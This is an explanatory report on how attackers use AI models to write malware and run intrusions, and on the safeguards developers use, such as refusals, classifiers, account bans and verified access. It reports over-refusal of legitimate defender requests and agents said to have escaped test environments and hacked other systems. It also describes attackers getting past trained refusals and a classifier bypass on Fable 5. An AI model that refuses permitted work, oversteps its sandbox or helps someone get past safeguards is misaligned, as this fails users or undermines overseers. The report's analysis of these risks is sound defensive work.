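Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone ignore defenders' use of AI. They want future evaluations to include active defenders, though this would cost more and make the results depend on the defenders' skill. Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. To test that, researchers would have to give AI to only the attackers, only the defenders, both and neither, and compare how often the attackers got in. Hypothetically, AI might raise attackers' success by 40 percentage points (from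 20% to 60%) against defenders without it, but by only 5 (from 10% to 15%) against defenders who had it.

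## How attackers have used AI to write malicious software

Evidence about real attackers is messier than evidence from a controlled study because it comes from companies that each see only part of an attack. An AI company can read what its users ask for, but it may never learn what they did with the code. A security company can examine malicious files and see which ones reach its customers, but it often can't tell who or what wrote them. Investigators know a lot about the break-ins they respond to but little about others. Most of these companies sell AI models or security products, and their findings can help sales.

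### What banned users asked Claude to do

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned from its Claude models for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorted 13,873 recorded actions into the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour. Users of 560 accounts (67%) had sought help developing malware. Users of only 54 accounts (6.5%) had involved Claude in lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a breached network.

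Most of these users evidently wanted help preparing an attack, and few had Claude help them spread through a network. Many may never have broken into one, but some may have got in and done the rest by hand or with ready-made tools, and others may have switched to another company's model. Anthropic can't see any of that, or the users it failed to catch. The 832 accounts also include only banned accounts for which the company had enough detail to classify the user's activity.

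Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up three parts: how threatening the user appears, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their parts instead. A zero anywhere then makes the whole risk zero, because an attack that lacks an essential ingredient will fail. Two imaginary accounts, with invented marks out of ten, show the difference:

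| Account | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote working malware, no known victim | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Did moderate damage with some help from AI | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 |

Multiplication gives the first account a risk score of zero, while addition scores it slightly higher than the second. Addition makes sense for Anthropic because it wants its investigators to notice a user like the first before there is a victim. The drawback, which Guru and colleagues acknowledge, is that a high score doesn't mean an attack worked or was likely to.

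The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may have contributed, and a company that investigates misuse all year will get better at recognising it. But better detection seems unlikely to explain the whole rise. There was about one riskier account for every two low-risk ones in the first half, and about five for every four in the second. If the mix of users had not changed, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching the riskier accounts, relative to the others.

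The kind of help that users wanted also changed. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study, reports that AI-assisted phishing (the use of deceptive messages to get access) fell by 8.6%, while the use of AI to find valid accounts inside a breached network rose by 8.9%. These shifts are consistent with the risk scores but aren't independent evidence, because the score gives particular weight to work inside networks. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the study, because it sells Claude to businesses and security teams, and the study advertises both the model's abilities and the company's vigilance.

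Guru and colleagues found that a user's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. Cisco's Talos group, which studied logs of attackers' requests to AI models, seems to disagree. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, concludes that attackers' existing skill largely determines what they get out of AI. Novices ended up with malicious programs that technically worked but did little, and had trouble improving them, while skilled attackers got far more sophisticated results.

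Both findings can be true, because a novice can make a request as dangerous as an expert's, which raises the score, without knowing how to use the answer. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the logs came from hackers who had accidentally exposed them online, so more careful attackers are probably missing. Cisco sells security products, so it also benefits when customers worry about AI.

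### How much AI-linked malware reached real computers

The 560 accounts show that many people want AI to help write malware, but not whether that malware ever infected anything. Only 12 of Unit 42's 405 AI-linked samples had turned up on the computers of Palo Alto Networks customers. Unit 42 concluded from this that creating malware and deploying it against a defended network are different problems, and that malware authors had not yet solved the second with AI. Kovacs (2026) drew the same conclusion in the headline *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*.

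The figure supports this reading less well than it seems to, mainly because the data are old. Unit 42 published the study in August 2026, but its records from customers' computers cover only December 2024 to June 2025, so the 12 cannot include malware that first appeared after that. The records also end before the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and before every later case in which an agent carried out much of an attack.

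Many of the other 393 samples were not intended for use in attacks. Researchers had written some as demonstrations, and security teams had submitted others while testing their own defences. The 393 also included ordinary malware that borrowed the name of an AI product, such as cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename. A demonstration that never leaves the laboratory does not show how hard it is to deploy malware.

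The 12 are also a count of files, and one file can be used in many attacks. A fake recipe-finding app, which Unit 42 classes as a disguised AI application, turned up at more than 50 organisations. There is also no comparable figure for malware unrelated to AI. If only 3% of ordinary samples had appeared on the same computers, the AI-linked samples would have reached them at no lower a rate. Palo Alto Networks has an interest in the conclusion that its existing products are enough.

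Most of the 12 files belonged to FunkSec, a family of ransomware that several researchers believe AI partly wrote. Unit 42 identified seven distinct builds from the first six days of January 2025 and thinks this pace suggests AI assistance. This is weak evidence, because a programmer can also produce several builds in a week by making small changes, and the number of builds doesn't show how much changed between them. Palo Alto's software raised an alert for every build that ran on a customer's computer, so any AI assistance didn't keep those builds from being detected.

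Arctic Wolf, another anti-malware company, found far more files with signs of AI involvement, counting 22,331 in malware collections between February 2025 and February 2026. Most of its detection rules looked for traces that models tend to leave in code, such as emoji, tutorial-like comments and leftover references from a web search. Emoji in one type of Windows script accounted for 30% of the matches.

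A count like this can be too high, because people also use emoji and copy well-commented code from tutorials, or too low, because a careful author can delete the traces. In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Zorz (2026) interviewed Lindsay Kaye, an experienced malware analyst who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security. Kaye said in November that comments and emoji can give away an AI-written script, but that much of this evidence is gone from compiled code. To Kaye's knowledge, none of the malware Kaye had reverse-engineered in that job was written entirely by AI. Even an expert had to qualify that answer, so automatic counts deserve considerable caution.

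Arctic Wolf's analysts read only 92 of the files by hand. Some could not run because they relied on a software component that doesn't exist, and one presented as a rootkit (malware that hides deep in a system) had bugs that stopped it from working as one. The company tied 1.4% of all the files to known groups and attributed most of the rest to unknown or less skilled authors. But some of the unknown authors may be skilled, since skilled authors have more reason to hide their identity.

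When the files were collected, 39% had triggered no alert from antivirus products that recognise known malware. Arctic Wolf takes this as a sign of new code or deliberate evasion, but some of the files might also have been harmless. The company's own products blocked most of the samples it ran in its laboratory, and much of its report describes those products.

Arctic Wolf's monthly figures jumped from 155 files in February 2025 to 1,441 in March, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model. They peaked at 2,454 in August and had fallen to 1,321 by February 2026. The figures are incomplete, so the fall may not be real. If it is, attackers may have lost interest, or newer models and more careful users may be leaving fewer of the traces that Arctic Wolf's rules detect.

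### Two attacks with clumsy code

On 3 June 2026, an intruder logged in to an organisation's server with a stolen password and ran a script that listed its users and computers. Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* concludes that AI wrote the script. The script's title called it "fully fixed", possibly because the intruder had kept pasting error messages into a chatbot until the errors stopped. The script still contained a placeholder where the name of a real server belonged. It also produced a nicely formatted web page of its results, which an intruder would have little use for.

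None of this stopped the attack. About half an hour later, the intruder installed a legitimate file-copying program that criminals often use to steal data. Huntress, which sells network monitoring, says that AI did not fundamentally change the attack, which otherwise followed a familiar pattern. The intruder already had a working password, so the AI's script saved some effort on a fairly easy step. But the script was unique, so a scanner looking for known tools would not have recognised it.

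AI did much more of the work in a late-June attack that the cloud-security company Sysdig calls the first documented case of agentic ransomware. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER* that an agent broke into an exposed server through a known flaw, then moved on to a separate database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note. The agent also corrected its own mistakes. After one failed login, it found the cause and issued a working fix within 31 seconds.

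The attack made little sense as extortion because the victim could not get the records back even by paying. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it. The payment address in the note appears as an example in Bitcoin's technical documentation. A model could easily have reproduced it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger. But the address is also real and has received about 46 bitcoin over the years, so the operator may control it. Clark could not tell which explanation was right. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* quotes an analyst at the security company Expel who also thought the address might be an AI invention.

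People also did more of the work than the word "agentic" suggests. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reports that a person chose the victim and set up the servers for the attack. The agent also had an administrator's password for the database, which it had not found during the attack, so somebody had probably obtained it earlier. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes the same Expel analyst as saying that the operator behaved like an amateur. This did not help the victim, because a competent criminal would have kept the key.

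The operator returned within weeks with a better program and the same contact address. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes ransomware that locks its encryption key so that only the operator can recover it, which lets the operator sell victims their data back. The ransomware also targets files that hold trained AI models, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to rebuild. When the first attempt to install the program failed, the agent devised another method in under six minutes.

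It isn't clear whether AI wrote the new ransomware or whether the ransomware harmed anyone. The agent entered through the same exposed server as in June, which was probably a decoy for observing attacks, since Clark's first report mentions text planted for the attacker to find. Even so, the lost key was evidently a beginner's mistake that the operator could correct, and it would be unwise to rely on such mistakes for lasting protection.

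### Whether deployment is still the hard part

The claim that AI makes malware easier to write but not to deploy fits the Huntress case well, but it fits less well with the espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic had detected the campaign in September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had Claude Code try to break into roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. According to Anthropic's statement, quoted in Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker*, they succeeded in a small number of cases.

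This campaign was unusual because of how much the attackers let AI decide, not because AI wrote malware. Guru and colleagues explain that the attackers connected Claude Code to freely available security-testing tools and let it choose how to use them. Anthropic said that AI performed 80–90% of the campaign, but PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that the figure met with scepticism. The percentage of work done by AI is weak evidence of who did the difficult parts. For example, if an agent runs a thousand routine checks and a person makes ten crucial decisions, the agent has performed 99% of the steps.

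In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provided stronger evidence. It describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and in most of them AI directly carried out or coordinated parts of the attack. By then the claim was no longer true of capable groups, though it may still be true of most novices. RAND's early results had similarly stopped holding once agents replaced chatbots. Anthropic calls the cases its most notable and novel and says they aren't typical, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

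Anthropic's report directly challenges Unit 42's finding that AI changed how malware was written but did not help it get past security software. It describes a Russian-speaking espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had begun to recognise its malware and, if so, rewrote and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. Each new detection normally gives defenders time because attackers have to rework their tools. Agents that do this work automatically could take most of that time away.

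The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It stole email from at least eight of them, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. But it got in mainly by tricking people into approving a sign-in, which needs no malware. Anthropic gives no figure for how often the rebuilt malware got past defences, and says only that such attackers can outpace defenders "at least in theory". Security products that monitor a program's behaviour may still catch the malware after a rewrite. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* covers the same operations, but it relies on Anthropic's report and doesn't independently confirm it. In July, Microsoft had separately described one of the group's methods, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi.

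AI also helped attackers who were already inside a network. Anthropic links several of the break-ins to affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. In one case, the attackers used a single stolen access token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they took more than 2,100 tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic says that the people giving the instructions often may not have understood the systems they were stealing from. Axios reported a similar case in July. The security company Sygnia found that a lone hacker using AI had completed an attack in 72 hours that would normally take weeks.

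Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen credentials, as the Huntress case did, so getting in still often depends on something other than clever code. Other cases in Anthropic's report show AI helping with entry as well:

- A lone French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in website software, and it worked on at least four sites. In a separate break-in at a political campaign platform, the activist's agents copied about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions.
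- A group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, had agents search security and network products for flaws around the clock. One of their systems produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

Anthropic presents both cases as evidence that AI can replace skill. That's plausible, but nobody knows what these people could have done without AI. The activist had built a custom scanning tool, and one of the students was interviewing for a job in offensive security. The students' dozen findings were only "possible" zero-days, and earlier experience with AI-generated vulnerability reports suggests that some would have turned out to be false when checked.

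Cases since September do not show how far this has spread. CLOSEDQUORUM, the malware that queries four AI models as it runs, has no confirmed victims. In November, the National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, which suggests that ordinary criminals are now using AI in real operations, though against weaknesses that defenders already knew about. To measure the change, investigators would need to record AI's role in every break-in they handle and compare the results from year to year.

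There is less evidence that AI has made it easier to get paid. The ShinyHunters affiliates already belonged to a criminal economy with buyers for stolen data and an established method of extortion. Another group in Anthropic's report sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of stolen data, either as a ransom or from a buyer, but there is no record of anyone paying. JadePuffer's first victim had no reason to pay.

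Some criminals can earn money from AI-written software without breaking into anything. In advertising fraud, criminals collect payment for advertisements that no real customer sees, often through mobile apps and game sites made for the purpose. Kaye, who works mainly on this type of fraud, told Zorz that campaigns now involve hundreds of apps rather than tens because AI has made the apps much easier to produce. The apps look mass-produced and share technical features, which helps investigators connect them, but new ones appear much faster than before.

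## What limits misuse: refusals, restricted access and release decisions

The attackers in Anthropic's reports used Claude, although the company forbids such use and trains its models to refuse it. Refusing the right people is difficult because attackers and defenders often need the same help. For example, the shop's owner might give a model the code for the order page and ask whether one customer can see another customer's order, so that she can fix the page. A thief who wanted the customers' addresses could ask in the same words.

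Security specialists call abilities that help both attackers and defenders dual-use. A company with hundreds of reported vulnerabilities may build exploits for some of them to find out which ones matter, and an analyst has to discuss malware in detail to remove it. Some requests are plainly malicious, but whether many others are legitimate depends on who owns the system and what the user will do next, which the text of the request doesn't show. Developers therefore combine several measures, all of which hinder some legitimate work.

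### Trained refusals

Developers train a model to refuse much as they train it to write code. They reward it for declining harmful requests and for helping with harmless ones. The tendency to refuse is then stored in the model's parameters and needs no separate system. But the conversation is the model's only information about the user, so it can't check who is asking.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined how refusals affect defenders. The study used 2,390 requests from student teams protecting live systems in a US competition, so every request was legitimate. Three models refused or gave only vague help on 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% for malware analysis, but zero for reading logs. Students who said they had permission were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8% against 11.6%).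 The models had no way to verify such claims, which attackers also make.

All three models date from 2024, so these percentages are out of date, but the complaint persists. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused.

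Refusals also fail in the other direction, when a user gets a model to help with something it should decline. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get past its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the requests were built to defeat earlier models, so the comparison favours Astra. But half of them came from an automated attacker that wasn't used in Astra's training, so memorisation alone doesn't explain the improvement. A determined attacker will keep trying, however, and about one request in twelve still got through this layer.

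Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue that developers should judge a request by its technical substance instead of its stated intent. Developers would weigh how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much damage could follow, how technically complex the task is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users need it. The question about the order page would do well on this test because owners often ask such things and the fix is simple. The conflict remains, since an answer can be very useful to both attackers and defenders, but the framework requires developers to state which trade-off they have chosen.

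### Classifiers that block requests

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks what goes into the main model and what comes out. Since developers train it separately, a trick that works on the main model may not work on the classifier. OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to pick out messages about security or biology. A slower model then decides whether the answer breaks the company's rules and blocks it if so. Other classifiers monitor the numbers that the main model computes internally as it writes. If they detect signs that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer until a second check has finished.

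Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. When a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user, rather than simply refusing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions. In the company's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on the attack tasks.

That protection comes partly from blocking requests that are probably innocent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says that the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An invented example shows why such a margin is expensive. Suppose that 1,000 of a million sessions are malicious:

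| | Normal setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious sessions caught | 95% | 99% |
| Share of harmless sessions blocked by mistake | 1% | 3% |
| Malicious sessions blocked | 950 | 990 |
| Harmless sessions blocked | 9,990 | 29,970 |

The stricter setting blocks 40 more malicious sessions and 19,980 more harmless ones, or about 500 harmless sessions for each additional malicious one. Even at the normal setting, more than nine in ten blocked sessions are harmless, because attackers are rare.

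Developers can reduce the burden on legitimate users by making the classifier more accurate. When Anthropic released new models in September, it said that some users would see roughly 60% fewer security-related interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The founder of a company that routes requests to different models told Axios that customers had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If such customers move to a model with weaker safeguards, the strict classifier will have limited misuse of Anthropic's model without preventing much misuse overall.

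Classifiers fail too. Testers in an external contest spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal bypass for Fable 5, meaning one that works across a wide range of forbidden tasks. However, the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such bypasses, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people using them.

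### Monitoring and banning accounts

Companies also look at an account's activity over time, because a series of requests can reveal more than a single one. OpenAI may respond to a suspicious pattern by watching the account more closely, making the model more cautious with that user, asking the user to apply for verified access, or banning the account. For accounts considered high-risk, GPT-6 Astra declines most of the dual-use security work it would do for other users.

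Monitoring stops people only after they have had some help from the model. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over a year had all been active long enough for its investigators to classify their activity. A banned user can also open another account or switch to another company. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" because some valuable defensive work looks suspicious.

Customers also lose some privacy. Anthropic began requiring all traffic on Fable 5 and its other most capable models, including traffic from business customers, to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks spread over many requests. It promises not to train on the data. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) admits that the policy carries "real costs for us with customers", and the company has since exempted some organisations.

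### Verified access for security professionals

If the text can't show who is asking, a company can find out by other means and relax its safeguards for people who pass. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company revised in October, has three levels:

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
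| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that want Red Team Access also need background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence such as professional certificates or earlier test reports. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. At every level, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that flood a service with traffic. It warns that its safeguards may sometimes block approved work.

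OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained specially for security work. The company's figures show how much the ordinary safeguards block:

| Share of tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, ordinary access | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
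|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building an exploit to confirm a flaw | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

OpenAI chose these tasks to check whether its safeguards get in the way of useful defensive work. The safeguards evidently prevent nearly all work of these two kinds for anyone without verified access. That is deliberate and may be right, but it hinders unverified defenders far more than one would expect from a 12% refusal rate.

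On a separate set of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits into one attack, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary access and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the special model behind Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. A company can give a large group of defenders most of what they need and reserve the most dangerous help for a smaller group.

Verification confirms a person's identity but not their intentions. One of the students whose agents searched security products for flaws was interviewing for a job in offensive security, and might have looked like a good applicant for access. Attackers can also steal an approved account, so both companies require members to use stronger login protection. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". They do leave a name and a record, which should deter some people. The burden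 of verification falls mainly on small organisations, and a shop owner with no security staff is unlikely to apply.

### Limited release

A developer that doesn't trust its safeguards can withhold a model from the public. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, so that its Project Glasswing partners could repair important software before similar models became common. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, to join the original 50 or so. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

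Choosing partners this way protects many people per invitation, but it leaves out nearly everyone who has software to defend. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. Even if only 100,000 do, the 200 or so partners would be about one in five hundred of them.

A limited release also doesn't last. In the same announcement, on June 2, Anthropic said that a general release would need safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built. On June 9 it released one underlying model as both Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards and is available to everybody, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer and is for Glasswing partners. Anthropic itself decided that the safeguards were now "robust enough". Government bodies and private firms had been helping to test them for weeks, so the change was less sudden than it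 looks.

Three days later, on June 12, the US government overruled it, using export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models after Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it suspended the models for all customers. It objected that the bypass had exposed only abilities that weaker models already had, and said that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the one exploit in the report.

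The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily people can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. The June bypass would score low on the first criterion. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear what role the government wanted before a release, and that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request.

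### Open-weight models

Nearly all of these measures depend on a company controlling access to the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without classifiers, account checks or bans, and its developer can't take it back. Trained refusals come with the download, but users can remove them with further training. AISI calls the growing abilities of these models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

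A model's size gives some protection against misuse. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even a copy compressed to four bits per parameter would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of an office computer. Most people who want to use it have to pay a hosting company, which could choose to monitor them, but a criminal group with money can rent the hardware and run the model itself.

The lag AISI found in July was four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. If it stays at four to seven months, restricting a closed model gives defenders about half a year.

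### Leaving attacks out of the training data

A developer can still control what an open-weight model learns before release. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

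Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.5 percentage points over its predecessor. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The remaining gain apparently came from material that Moonshot kept, much of it presumably ordinary code and reasoning. This fits the view of Carlini and colleagues that Mythos Preview's security skill grew out of general improvements in coding. A model that can follow data through a program and notice a missing check can find a vulnerability even if it has never been shown an attack.

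Attack and coding skill may be easier to separate than this one experiment suggests. The filter may have missed a lot, since bug reports, patches and manuals all explain how software fails. The failure rate on the test also doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, and the loss might be larger on harder tasks, which a test with scores above 90% can't measure well. But anyone can train the published model further on the missing material, and an agent with internet access can look some of it up. Removing the material also makes the model less useful to defenders who need to test their own systems. I think this filtering slows unskilled users down a little and does less against capable groups.

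### How developers rate cyber risk

Developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly by rating what it could do without them. OpenAI's rules include a "High" and a "Critical" level for cyber capability. To be rated Critical, a model must be able either to exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or to attack such a system in a new way. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to GPT-6 Astra in September and later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating.

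OpenAI's evidence included tests in which experts supervised GPT-6 Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. The model broke out of a web browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. A perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws was weaker evidence, because the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one that it had memorised.

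One browser and one operating system may not count as "many" systems, and OpenAI reports that the outside evaluator Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI therefore had to use judgement in its rating, and it chose the more cautious option. AISI's results on its Zero Energy range have since supported that choice.

OpenAI announced the rating on September 1 and released the model two days later. The rating raised the standard for safeguards, including inside the company, because a model with these abilities could break into other systems even without a malicious user. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development while it isolated its training systems and added monitoring that can stop an agent. The weakness of this arrangement is that the same company writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

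### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is the main binding law that directly covers such models. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default, this category includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, including by testing them against deliberate misuse, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models from attack. The Act's preamble lists offensive cyber capabilities among the risks providers should consider. These duties also apply to open-weight models with systemic risk.

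The EU AI Act lets providers choose their own safety measures, and the European Commission judges whether those measures are adequate. The Act doesn't limit how good a model may be at hacking, or require classifiers or verified access. The Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

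The Act may not cover tests run before release. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, after both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which has passed. The companies' recent promises to the White House to hire outside auditors are voluntary. California has a binding law that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The federal government can also act without a law written for AI, as it did in June when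 it imposed export controls with little warning and, in Anthropic's view, little explanation.

### Broad access or restriction

People who favour restriction mostly want time for repairs. Releasing a model that can find exploits helps attackers at once, while repairs can take months, as the backlog of unpatched open-source flaws shows. An open release also cannot be undone. Willison (2026), an independent developer with no model to sell, supported restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

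OpenAI argues that defenders should have wide access because they have less and less time before attackers use AI at scale. Attackers can turn to open-weight models, while a hospital or bank usually has to follow its supplier's rules, so safeguards may slow the defender more than the attacker. Small organisations suffer most, since developers rarely include them among the partners who get access. OpenAI sells the access it recommends, and Anthropic gained a lot of attention from a model it described as too dangerous to release.

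The companies disagree less than it seems, because both now let many people search for and repair flaws but let fewer get help with exploits. That seems sensible, since owners can use a list of flaws immediately and most don't need a working exploit to fix a flaw. Half a year of restriction may not do much good, however, if the extra time produces more reports but few more repairs. Paying maintainers to fix the flaws that models have already found would make each month of delay more useful.
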